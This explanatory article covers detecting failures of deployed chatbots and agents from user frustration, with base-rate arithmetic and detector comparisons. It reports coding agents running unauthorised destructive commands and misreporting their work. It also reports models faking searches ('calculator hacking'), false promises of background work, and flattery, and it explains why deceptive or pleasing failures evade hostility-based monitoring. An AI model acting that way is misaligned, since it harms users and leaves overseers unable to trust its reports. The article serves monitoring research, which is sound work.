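# User frustration and hostility as a sign that a deployed AI model is failing

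## What user frustration is and how it could reveal a failing model

User frustration is the displeasure people show when a computer system does not give them what they want. With chatbots and other products built on large language models (programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text), it can be a repeated question, a sharp correction or a string of insults. Developers test a model before they release it, but their tests cover only the situations they thought of. Users' reactions after release are evidence of how the model performs in other situations, and researchers inside and outside the AI companies now search real conversations for such reactions.

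In an invented example, a man asks a chatbot when the last train home leaves on Sunday. It answers 23:40, which is the weekday time. He rephrases the question and gets the same answer. He points out that 23:40 is from the weekday timetable and that Sunday trains stop earlier. The chatbot apologises, then repeats 23:40. He calls it a useless bloody machine and closes the window without clicking the thumbs-down button.

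His second question is a rephrasing, which repeats a request in different words after an unsatisfactory answer. His complaint about the timetable is pushback, a message that corrects, rejects or objects to what the system just did. The swearing is hostility, which covers insults and threats aimed at the system, whatever their cause. The useless apology is a conversational breakdown, a point where something the system said stops the dialogue from continuing smoothly. In DSTC6's *Dialogue Breakdown Detection*, a public research challenge, entrants wrote software that labels each system reply as a breakdown, a possible breakdown or neither.

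He was frustrated throughout the exchange, even while he was still polite. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) follows the psychologist Berkowitz in defining frustration as the emotional state that results when an obstacle prevents someone from satisfying a need. A chat log records only words and timings, so researchers can study only the frustration that people show. Hostility is a poor proxy for frustration, because a bored teenager may insult a chatbot for fun without being frustrated, and many frustrated people never swear.

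A thumbs-down from the man would have been explicit feedback, which is a rating or report that a user makes on purpose. He left implicit feedback instead, which is evidence about the quality of an answer that somebody else has to infer from what he wrote and did. Researchers define these terms differently. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts corrections as explicit along with ratings, and keeps "implicit" for passive traces such as clicks and skips. For monitoring, it is useful to ask whether the user meant to grade the answer, which the man with the train did not, since he was trying to get home.

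The wrong train time is a model failure, meaning any output or action that does not do what the user legitimately needed, whatever the reason. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended, such as deceiving the user. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes a user who waited for hours because the assistant kept promising to work in the background and quoting delivery times. The assistant could not do the work, and its later statements about progress contradicted its earlier ones. In misuse, the user is responsible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hacker who gets a model to help attack critical infrastructure. If the model refuses and the hacker curses at it, the frustration is real, but the model has not failed, because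 the hacker's need was not legitimate.

Researchers define misalignment differently. Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, use the term only for harm that an AI system causes knowingly and against its developer's intent. They call harm that the system did not foresee a mistake. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, include unintentional mistakes but count a failure only if the developer using the agent visibly objected to it. Their definition therefore excludes failures that the developer never notices, such as the deletion of a file that nobody misses.

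### From the fault to the alarm

The approach rests on an intuition, stated by Sheahan, that when a model does not benefit its users, they react in ways that show it, consciously or not. Five things have to happen after a fault for that reaction to become a warning, and any of them can fail. The user has to notice the fault, be bothered by it and show it. Then somebody has to keep a record of the conversation, and a detector, which may be a person, a word list or another model, has to find the reaction in that record.

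People often don't make the effort needed to notice a model's errors. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 users of conversational agents. One admitted to checking only the high-level structure of an answer, "more of a gut check", and another copied and pasted answers when short of time.

People who do notice a model's errors may not mind them much. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), college students submitted their own ChatGPT conversations with a note on how each had gone. One student went through 16 follow-up exchanges, estimated that the answers were inaccurate about a tenth of the time, and rated the conversation 4 out of 5.

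Users can also be frustrated without showing it in the chat. One of Sharma's interviewees usually yells at the system three or four times before opening a new chat, so the frustration appears in the log. Others restart straight away, try a competing model or finish the job by hand. Several could tell that an answer was wrong but couldn't explain why, and inexperienced users tended to give up because they didn't know they could give feedback. Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier dataset, WildFeedback, in which only 38,992 of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations (under 4%) contained any feedback, and much of that was as terse as "wrong". Tang and colleagues point out that developers who work with coding agents can also reject the output or edit the code themselves without comment, and the chat log won't include these actions.

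The record of conversations can be incomplete. OpenAI's study included conversations only if the users' settings allowed it. An input filter, a rule or classifier that blocks or removes messages because of their content, can also discard the angriest messages before anyone analyses them.

A warning can still be lost at the last step, when the detector misses a user's frustration. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues work at a company whose automated telephone-style assistant books appointments and routes callers. Its live system looked for frustration by matching a list of swear words, insults and negative expressions. On their test conversations, the list never raised a false alarm, but it found only 1% of the conversations that human annotators had marked as frustrated.

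### Callers, searchers and voice assistants

The idea is much older than language models. Around 2000, the US defence research agency DARPA was funding telephone systems that booked flights by voice. In *Prosody-Based Automatic Detection of Annoyance and Frustration in Human-Computer Dialog*, Ang, Dhillon and colleagues used recordings of 837 calls to such systems, made between November 1999 and August 2001. They wanted to detect angry callers so that they could be transferred to a human operator. Five students listened to 21,899 utterances and labelled the emotion in each. About 7.6% of the labels were "annoyed" and 0.7% were "frustrated". The callers weren't planning real trips, and Ang and colleagues expected real travellers to be more annoyed.

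The students agreed with one another only about 71% of the time, even after the researchers merged annoyance and frustration into one class, so the two most experienced labellers reviewed the disputed cases together. Against those settled labels, a classifier that used pitch, loudness, timing and the caller's repetitions was right 75.2% of the time, on a test weighted so that guessing would score 50%. Human labellers had also marked whether the caller was repeating a request or correcting the system. That mark alone predicted annoyance better than the words of the utterance alone, scoring 69.8% compared with 65.6%.

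Search engine operators could not hear their users' voices, so they relied on clicks and presumed that a search had worked if the user clicked a result. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013), a Microsoft study, describes a search where that presumption was wrong. A user searched for an accident in Greenfield, Minnesota, clicked a result and spent 36 seconds on the page, which described a different accident from two years earlier. The user then typed a longer query about a woman killed in an accident there.

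The study's simple rule was that a similar query within about five minutes implies the user was dissatisfied with the first. To test richer versions of this rule, Hassan and colleagues had at least three judges assess each of roughly 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries and decide whether the first had satisfied the user. Predicting success from clicks alone was right 39% of the time, worse than random guessing. Counting only clicks where the user stayed at least 50 seconds raised this to 61%. Using only whether the user had reformulated the query gave 79%, and a classifier that combined clicks and reformulation reached 84%.

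Most of the errors behind the 79% were missed cases. When the reformulation model labeled a search unsatisfactory, the judges agreed almost 98% of the time, but it missed nearly a third of the unsatisfactory searches because some people give up. Both figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers balanced the sample so that the rarer kind of case made up half of it, and they left out everyone who never typed a second query, about a third of searches in the wider logs. Satisfied users can also produce a burst of near-identical queries, for example by typing "how tall is" followed by one celebrity after another.

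*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon's voice assistant Alexa heard a request for the band Imagine Dragons as "play maj and dragons" and could not find the artist. Some customers gave up, and some asked for pop music instead. Others pronounced the name more carefully and got their song, unintentionally supplying the correction for everyone else.

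To collect such corrections, the Amazon team took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and split them into sessions in which consecutive utterances were no more than 45 seconds apart. They treated each session as a path through a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next step depends only on the current one. Every path ended in either "success" or "failure". The system then looked for rewrites that were more likely to succeed than the original request. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 30% of people who start with "maj and dragons" arrive at "imagine dragons", and that 90% of sessions succeed from there. The chance of succeeding through the rewrite is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The method in the paper compares this with the original wording's chance of success, so if that is only 5%, Alexa should use the rewrite without asking. In live tests,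 the method cut the rate of defective responses by more than 30% on the requests it rewrote.

The method worked because thousands of strangers making the same second attempt is much more informative than one person making it. It also generously counted a session as a success unless the customer cut Alexa off, or walked away after it had failed to handle the request. If a customer let the wrong song play to the end, that session counted as a success. How many errors this misses depends on how often people try again. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a month-long study in people's homes, counted 238 errors after which participants retried at least once and 108 after which they didn't retry.

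*Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021), an early study of generated conversation, examined a chatbot that talked to Alexa users about whatever they liked. Users expressed more dissatisfaction when the model made errors. But some complaints, such as those about privacy, also depended on the user's own attitudes and on whether earlier dissatisfaction in the conversation had gone unaddressed. Part of the anger in a message may therefore come from the user's attitudes or from something earlier in the conversation.

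### What chatbots and agents change

Asking again is still associated with failure, as it was in the search logs. Ojewale and colleagues analysed 194 student conversations. By the students' own account, 30.0% of those with at least one follow-up prompt failed, compared with 12.0% of single-turn conversations. The sample is small, the 25 students chose which conversations to submit, and many follow-ups are ordinary second questions.

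Coding agents, which edit files and run commands for developers, can make much more serious mistakes than voice assistants. When Alexa misheard a band's name, the user didn't get the song they wanted. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found that some executed destructive commands nobody had authorised, including changes to cloud infrastructure that put user data at risk. Others misreported the status of their own work.

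That second kind of fault is hard to detect from user reactions. Users notice a misheard title within a second or so, but a false report that a job is finished goes unnoticed until somebody checks, and the person it misleads may well say thank you. Shah and colleagues' example of misalignment is a system whose confident answers stand up to scrutiny by human overseers although the system knows they are incorrect. A user of such a system has no reason to be annoyed until the errors are discovered.

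Yet some faults are discovered only because a user complains. Sheahan describes a person who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data, without making clear whether it should clear certain cells or remove whole rows. The code removed whole rows, with no confirmation step or backup. This was a possible reading of the request, and the mistaken assumption became apparent only after the user ran the macro and wrote back, surprised and annoyed, that all the data was gone.

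## What a rise in anger can and cannot show: the arithmetic

The person who lost the spreadsheet data described the fault in the complaint, so one message was enough to find it. Most angry messages explain much less. A company that receives hundreds of them a day has to decide whether they are worth reading and what a sudden increase means.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot service handles 100,000 conversations a day and the model fails in 2% of them. Users turn hostile in 10% of the conversations with a failure and in 0.5% of the others, because some people swear at software even when it works. That makes 200 hostile conversations among the 2,000 with a failure and 490 among the 98,000 without one.

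Suppose the company flags all 690 hostile conversations, of which 200 contain a failure. The flag's precision, the share of flagged conversations that contain a failure, is then 29%. Its recall, the share of all failures that it flags, is 10%, because users stayed civil in the other 1,800. The base rate, the share of all conversations, flagged or not, that contain a failure, is 2%.

A precision of 29% is useful. A reviewer would have to read about 50 conversations chosen at random to find one failure, but only three or four hostile ones. Civility is much weaker evidence. Of the 99,310 conversations without hostility, 1.8% contain a failure, which is only slightly below the base rate.

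### Base rates and false alarms

The 29% precision depends heavily on the 2% base rate. If b is the share of conversations in which the model fails, h is the share of those failures that make users hostile, and f is the share of other conversations that turn hostile anyway, then precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f). The table keeps h and f the same as in the invented service and changes only b.

| Base rate of failures | Hostile, with a failure | Hostile, without a failure | Precision |
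|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 2% | 200 | 490 | 29% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 69% |

Forgetting this dependence is the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. The right row for a real service depends on what counts as a failure. The students whose chats Ojewale and colleagues collected reported not getting what they wanted in 23.1% of conversations. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. So hostility could be a decent guide to unhelpful answers but a terrible guide to rare, serious failures on the same service. Companies rarely know their base rates exactly, and *Evaluating Deception, Not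 Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with defences against impersonation scams, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of them.

When the thing a detector looks for is rare, false alarms usually limit how useful the detector is. Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which is about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, where nearly all the traffic is innocent. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives a recent example from the detection of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of the images that one detector flags are in fact synthetic. For an ensemble of several detectors, the figure is 13%, because the ensemble raises false alarms 9.4 times as often.

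In the invented service, if every failure made the user hostile instead of one in ten, precision would rise from 29% to 80%, the most that change could achieve. Cutting background hostility to a tenth of its level would also give 80%, and further cuts would raise precision further. A company can't raise the share of failures that make users hostile, but it can reduce the background hostility it counts by discounting users who swear in every conversation.

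### Weaker signals

Hostility in the invented service is a strong signal because it is 20 times as common in failures as elsewhere. Real signals can be much weaker. Sheahan reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for its models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a flag of this strength marks 10% of conversations and that 1% of all conversations contain a violation.

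If r is the violation rate among unflagged conversations, the rate among flagged ones is 2r. The flagged tenth contributes 0.2r to the overall rate and the rest contributes 0.9r, for a total of 1.1r. The flag therefore catches 0.2/1.1, or about 18%, of violations, compared with 10% for a random tenth of the traffic. Since the overall rate is 1%, r is about 0.91% and the rate among flagged conversations is about 1.8%, so about 98% of them contain no violation. If "twice as likely" instead means twice the average for all traffic, the flag catches 20% of violations and 98% of flagged conversations still contain none.

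The student chats allow a similar calculation with real figures. If every conversation with a follow-up prompt is flagged, the flag covers 61.5% of the conversations that Ojewale and colleagues analysed and catches about 36 of the 45 failures, a recall of 80%. That recall is less impressive than it sounds, because a random 61.5% of conversations would include about 61.5% of the failures. Precision is 30%, not far above the base rate of 23.1%.

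The more traffic a flag covers, the less the failure rate among flagged conversations can exceed the overall rate. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used an AI judge (a language model instructed to label conversations) and found friction in 49.7% of the conversations it analysed. If a flag covers half of all conversations, the failure rate among them can be at most twice the overall rate, even if every failure is flagged. Friction also doesn't show who was at fault. In 19.4% of the cases with friction, it started with the user, mostly through a vague request. In another 42.0%, the user was vague and the model then misread the request. Whether these count as model failures depends on whether the model should have asked what the user meant.

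A weak flag can still be useful as a first pass. Sheahan used worsening mood this way, to choose conversations for an AI judge to examine. Suppose the judge detects 80% of violations and wrongly reports one in 2% of clean conversations. It would report 80 real violations and 198 false ones in 10,000 conversations drawn at random from the example above, compared with about 146 real and 196 false in the 10,000 flagged conversations. Its precision would rise from 29% to 43% for the same amount of reading, but it would miss all 818 violations outside the flagged tenth.

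Human reviewers are an imperfect substitute for the judge. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes how people answer "negative" more often when true cases are rare, and so miss more of them. Someone who has just read 50 harmless conversations in a row is more likely to miss a violation in the 51st. Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope, because people who see the same mostly harmless material tend to make the same mistakes.

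### How large a fault must be to cause a spike

A company can also ignore individual conversations and watch the daily total of hostile ones. The 490 hostile conversations without a failure then interfere less with detecting failures, as long as their number stays about the same every day. How well this works depends on how much the total varies by chance.

We can model each conversation in the invented service as having a probability p = 0.0069 of turning hostile, which gives a variance of p(1 − p) = 0.00685 per conversation. If conversations are independent, their variances add, so the number of hostile conversations in a day of 100,000 has a variance of 685 and a standard deviation of about 26. Dividing that standard deviation by 100,000 gives the daily rate a standard error of 0.026 percentage points around its normal level of 0.69%.

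Suppose the company raises an alarm when the rate is three standard errors above normal, or about 79 extra hostile conversations a day. Chance alone would set it off roughly once in two years. A new fault raises the probability of hostility in each conversation it affects from 0.5% to 10%, adding an average of 0.095 hostile conversations per conversation affected. To reach the alarm threshold, the fault must therefore affect about 79/0.095 ≈ 830 conversations, or 0.8% of the day's traffic, which increases the number of failures by about two fifths. Even a fault of this size would set off the alarm on only about half of all days, because chance lowers the count as often as it raises it.

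If a fault touches a share s of conversations, the number needed for a rise of three standard errors is n = 9p(1 − p) / (0.095s)², so a fault ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many conversations. For a fault in 35 of every 100,000, n is about 56 million, which the invented service would take a year and a half to collect. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found a fault about this rare in OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they report that about 35 of every 100,000 replies showed "calculator hacking", where the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The figure of 56 million holds only if users would notice this as often as they notice other failures, which seems very unlikely.

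Looking for the fault itself takes far fewer conversations. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would recognise any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 sampled replies, they could rule out new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000. By the same rule, roughly 57,000 replies would be enough for a fault as common as calculator hacking, about a thousandth of the 56 million conversations needed when counting hostile ones. The assumption of perfect recognition is generous, but even an audit that needed many times more replies would still need far fewer than 56 million.

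A very large service might collect 56 million conversations quickly, but more conversations reduce only the variation that comes from chance. Suppose the underlying hostility rate also drifts by 5% from day to day, because weekends differ from weekdays and exam weeks from holidays. Three times that drift is 0.10 percentage points, so on any single day a fault that affects less than about 1.1% of conversations stays below the alarm line, even with unlimited traffic. Averaging over many days helps only if the drift cancels out.

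Rates in real services seem to drift. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across OpenAI's releases and found that the typical rate varied more during one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. They measured misbehaviour rather than anger, but at least as many things can change the rate of anger.

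Splitting the traffic into groups can reveal a fault. If all 830 affected conversations come from one product with 10,000 conversations a day, that product's hostile count more than doubles, from 69 to about 148, a rise of more than nine standard deviations. But splitting also produces more false alarms. A company that watches 50 such groups, with the alarm set at three standard errors, should expect a false alarm about every two weeks.

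Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to its coding product in March and April 2026. Each affected a different part of the traffic at a different time. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to tell the complaints from "normal variation in user feedback".

### Other reasons for a spike

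A real rise in anger can have causes other than a worse model. Outages are the easiest of these to check, because the company's equipment records them. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), engineers detect infrastructure failures within minutes to hours, while faults in how a company measures its AI system can go unnoticed for months.

News is harder to rule out. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's US app store rose by 775% in a single day on 28 February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War, according to the market-data company Sensor Tower (cited in Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explained that ChatGPT would effectively replace Anthropic's models in classified work. Reviewers were angry about the contract rather than ChatGPT's answers. App reviews aren't chat messages, but people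 can also complain about the news to the chatbot itself.

An influx of new users can be enough to set off an alarm. If newcomers make up 10% of the invented service's traffic one day and swear in 1.5% of their conversations whatever the model does, they add 81 hostile conversations, slightly more than it takes to trigger the alarm. One type of conversation can also make up a larger share because another type has become less common. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They suggest that this may be partly because better models provoked fewer complaints about basic errors, so other conversations made up more of the feedback.

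A change of tone can also annoy people while the model improves in other ways. Sheahan's AI judges found that problems with GPT-5 were more likely to involve its tone, which was less colloquial than its predecessor GPT-4o's, but they also found fewer untrue statements. A company that tracked only user anger might have rolled back the more truthful model.

Filtering out complaints about prices and usage limits, on the grounds that they concern the terms of the service, can discard evidence of a fault. In the spring of 2026, some of Anthropic's customers reported that their limits were running out faster than expected, and Anthropic believes the cause was the same bug that made the product forgetful.

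A "model failure" can mean a failure of the trained model alone or of the whole deployed system. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system's behaviour as a function of the trained model, the software and instructions around it, and the people and setting it serves. A change in the outcome doesn't show which of these changed. In the Claude Code case, the causes were a default setting, a bug in how the software stored earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. Users got worse answers, so these were model failures in the broad sense, but retraining the model would have fixed none of them.

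### Separating the causes

The cleanest design is a randomised A/B test, which assigns people by chance to the new version or the old one over the same days. Outages, headlines and newcomers then affect both groups alike, apart from chance differences. The test needs more data than the simple daily count because both groups are noisy. If the invented service split its traffic in half, the new fault would have to affect about 1.7% of the new version's conversations for the difference between the groups to reach three standard errors in one day. With only 5% of traffic on the new version, the fault would have to affect 3.8% of them to reach that threshold in one day, or about 1% over two weeks. These figures are optimistic because the company would have to randomise people rather than conversations, and one person's bad mood can carry over into several conversations.

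An A/B test shows that the new version caused the anger, but not why. A disliked tone and a dangerous bug can produce the same difference between the groups, so somebody still has to read the messages to find the cause.

A staged release moves users to the new version in steps, for example 5%, then 25%, then everyone. If the version is at fault, hostility should rise among users who have moved and stay flat among those who haven't. Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that might make its coding product less capable. If volunteers go first, though, the two groups differ in more than the version they use.

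Timing can be evidence against a suspected cause, even without a planned experiment. The rise that Sharma, McCain and colleagues found roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it built up over several months instead of jumping at release, so they concluded that the release could not fully explain it. They also found that riskier topics had become more popular, but the rate rose within those topics too, so the change of topics could not fully explain the rise either.

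A company can remove differences in traffic by testing both versions on the same requests. It takes past conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has both versions write the next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a version of this for testing unreleased models. The same comparison would help after a spike in anger, because if the new version does no worse on the same requests, something else probably caused the spike. Users don't see the new replies, so a grader has to check them for errors directly. This helps when the company wants to know whether people are angry about the model's mistakes or only its manner.

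The weakness is that the replay has to resemble the live service. In their GPT-5.4 forecasts, Williams and colleagues made their largest error on calculator hacking, which turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. They attributed most of the error to differences between the replay and the live system. Anthropic's forgetfulness bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a replay without that idle time would have missed it.

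### Faults that please or deceive the user

All of this arithmetic assumes that a failure makes hostility more likely. There is a good argument that some of the most worrying failures don't, because a model can deceive users only while they don't notice, and flattery works only if they don't mind it.

If users in these conversations are no more hostile than anyone else, precision falls to the base rate and no amount of traffic will produce a spike. Hostility could even fall. Suppose users who enjoy flattery turn hostile in only 0.2% of conversations, and flattery spreads to 10% of the invented service's otherwise trouble-free traffic. The company would count about 30 fewer hostile conversations a day and might mistake the drop for an improvement.

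There is some evidence for this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations had higher thumbs-up rates than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's help. But the rate was far below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. This contrast fits the argument well, but some of the difference comes from how the researchers defined the categories. They identified the false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" and the harmful actions partly from expressions of regret.

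The argument covers only attempts that succeed, and an update can please most users without pleasing all of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and encouraged their doubts and anger. The small group who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, but by Sunday, two days after OpenAI finished releasing it to everyone, the company could see that something was wrong. OpenAI was watching internal signals as well as user feedback that weekend, so the discovery can't be credited to complaints alone.

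A user's bad mood can also expose a fault that the user never objected to. Sheahan describes someone who had ChatGPT polish increasingly desperate messages requesting a gift card from another person, a common pattern in romance scams. The system flagged the conversation because the messages themselves sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

Users also tend to find out eventually when a model deceives them about something they can check, as they did with ChatGPT's false promises of background work. But late discovery spreads their anger over many days. Suppose a bad release misleads users in 5,000 of the invented service's conversations on a single day. If they all found out at once, the resulting hostility would be enough to set off the alarm several times over. If they find out gradually over the next 50 days, each day brings about ten extra hostile conversations, too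 few to stand out on any one day because the count normally varies by 26.

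## How well software can detect frustration in text

A company can watch for a rise in frustration only if its software recognises frustration, and most cheap methods don't. An invented phone call shows why. A woman tells a garage's automated assistant, "I need an appointment on Saturday." It offers Thursday at ten. She says "Saturday, please", and it apologises and offers Thursday at two. She asks, "Do you have anything at the weekend?" It offers Friday at nine. She says "Great, thanks a lot" and hangs up. She is plainly annoyed, but she never swears or complains, and her last words sound grateful.

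### A week of calls to a booking assistant

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested frustration detectors on real calls. They took a week of conversations with their company's assistant and kept those with more than one turn. In 270 of them the assistant was negotiating an appointment, and in 285 it was working out where to route the caller. Three in-house experts marked each conversation as frustrated or not. The paper doesn't include the experts' guidelines, but its instructions to the language models list the signs that the researchers had in mind. These include abuse, open complaints, repeated requests, rejected suggestions and long conversations that leave the task unfinished.

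The experts' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.48, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This corresponds to two experts giving the same label roughly 77% of the time. The researchers settled the disagreements by hand, so some of a detector's "errors" are on conversations the experts also disagreed about.

They compared four approaches. The first was the company's live keyword list. The second used ready-made classifiers, small models that label text by sentiment or emotion. The third computed ten features of each conversation, such as its length and the similarity of consecutive requests, and fitted a simple statistical model to them. The fourth gave a large language model a description of frustration and asked it for a yes or no, and some versions also included two worked examples. The table gives the scores for finding frustrated conversations. F1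 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sentiment classifier, last message | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Sentiment classifier, whole conversation | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Emotion classifier for service dialogues, last message | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Emotion classifier for service dialogues, whole conversation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
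| General emotion classifier, last message | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| General emotion classifier, whole conversation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Breakdown features | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no examples | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The scores imply that users were frustrated in about a third of the conversations. Flagging every conversation would therefore have given a precision of 0.33, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.50, which is no worse than the sentiment classifier's result on whole conversations.

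The keyword list's perfect precision means very little, because its rounded scores are consistent with it having flagged only one of roughly 180 frustrated conversations. Callers used about three words at a time and eight in a whole call, so they had little chance to swear. They mostly showed frustration by repeating themselves, and the list would find nothing in the garage call.

A sentiment classifier that sees only the woman's last message, "Great, thanks a lot", would probably label it positive. If it sees the whole call, it also has to process the assistant's side, and Hernandez Caralt and colleagues found that a system's apologies can outweigh what the caller expressed. The classifiers they tested also did not treat a repeated request as a sign of frustration, and the emotion classifiers gave too much weight to "uh" and "ah".

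Much of the language models' advantage came from reading the whole conversation. GPT-4o's F1 score, averaged over frustrated and calm conversations, fell from 0.86 to 0.67 when it received only the caller's last message. The sentiment classifier scored 0.65 on the same measure.

A language model would have a fair chance of judging the garage call correctly, although Hernandez Caralt and colleagues found that the models did poorly on conversations of up to three turns, and that call is barely longer. In long negotiations, every method made the opposite error and raised false alarms. A caller who cheerfully says "no" to five appointments and takes the sixth produces much the same text as a frustrated one. The researchers told the models in the prompt to expect some back and forth, but the false alarms continued.

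The wording of a prompt also affects how much a model flags. The AI judge in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* found friction in about half of all conversations, but its instructions were to look for any friction, breakdown, difficulty or misalignment, which is far broader than frustration.

These scores would be lower on a service with fewer frustrated callers. Without examples, GPT-4o flagged 17% of the calm calls. If 5% of callers were frustrated instead of a third, and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 0.74 to about 0.23. The version with two examples flagged only 3% of calm calls, so its precision would be about 0.54, but it would miss a third of the frustrated callers. A company whose callers are mostly content should probably prefer that version, despite its lower F1 in the table.

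Even when software correctly flags frustration, that doesn't establish that the system failed. Some callers in the study were frustrated because no suitable appointment was free. If the garage has no Saturday appointments, the assistant's only fault is not telling the caller that.

### Judging the reply instead of the reaction

Other research tries to detect when a system's reply derails the conversation. *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge*, by Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, describes a contest they ran for six teams in October 2015. In their example, a chatbot says it's nice to go shopping alone, then two replies later says it's fun to go shopping with somebody. A good detector should flag the second remark because it contradicts the first.

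For each reply by the system, annotators imagined themselves as the user and chose one of three labels to say whether it was easy to continue the conversation, difficult to continue it smoothly, or difficult to continue it at all. The organisers did not ask them to predict whether the real conversation would break down, which they thought would amount to guessing.

Thirty people labelled each reply in the test set, and they disagreed a lot, with a kappa of only 0.20. To handle this, the organisers took a majority vote in which the winning label had to reach a minimum share, and separately had detectors predict how the votes would split.

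Suppose 12 of 30 people call a reply fine, 10 call it a possible breakdown and 8 call it a breakdown. "Fine" has the most votes, but if the two breakdown labels are merged, as in much of the later work, breakdown wins by 18 to 12. A detector scored on how well it predicts the split has to get close to 40%, 33% and 27%, so its score doesn't depend on whether the labels are merged. Software can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other. The team that predicted the split best found only 14% of the breakdowns when the labels were merged and the majority vote decided which replies were breakdowns.

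The detector's input ends with the reply being judged, because the organisers wanted systems to avoid breakdowns before they happened. In the garage call, a detector of this kind could flag the first offer of Thursday before the woman reacted, and it would work equally well if she had hung up in silence. The weakness is that a wrong answer can be easy to continue from. If a chatbot gives the weekday time for a Sunday train, its reply is coherent, and an annotator who doesn't know the timetable would have no reason to mark it.

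Researchers have since tested large language models on a later edition of the contest's data, with contradictory results. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (Ghassel, Li and Zhu, 2025) reports that the best earlier system labelled 77.9% of English replies correctly. It reports 85.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, though only on a tenth of the data, and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4o on the full set. In *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025), GPT-4o scored only 67% on the English data, and 65% with an earlier prompt from Ghassel's group.

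The lower figures are no better than a program could get by flagging every reply. Mayr and colleagues' scores imply that about 65% of the English replies were breakdowns, so such a program would also have been right about 65% of the time. Its F1 would have been 0.79, compared with the 0.76 they report for GPT-4o. In Japanese, their detector was right 84% of the time. Different prompts may explain part of the 15-point gap between the two papers, but that is a large gap for one model on one test, and neither English figure is safe to rely on until somebody explains it.

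Ghassel and colleagues also tested the models on BETOLD, a set of 13,524 real service calls. A call is labeled a breakdown if the caller hung up late in the conversation or asked for a human, so no annotators are needed. GPT-4o did best, with 77.7% correct, but two thirds of the calls had no breakdown, so never flagging anything would have scored about 67%. To protect privacy, the dataset replaces the callers' words with codes for what they wanted, which probably made the task harder. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues decided against such labels because frustrated callers sometimes stay on the line and contented ones sometimes hang up for other reasons.

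### Recognising a repeated request

The best evidence of frustration in the garage call is that the woman asked for the same thing three times. To detect this, software has to determine that two requests mean the same thing and that the answer between them didn't resolve the request.

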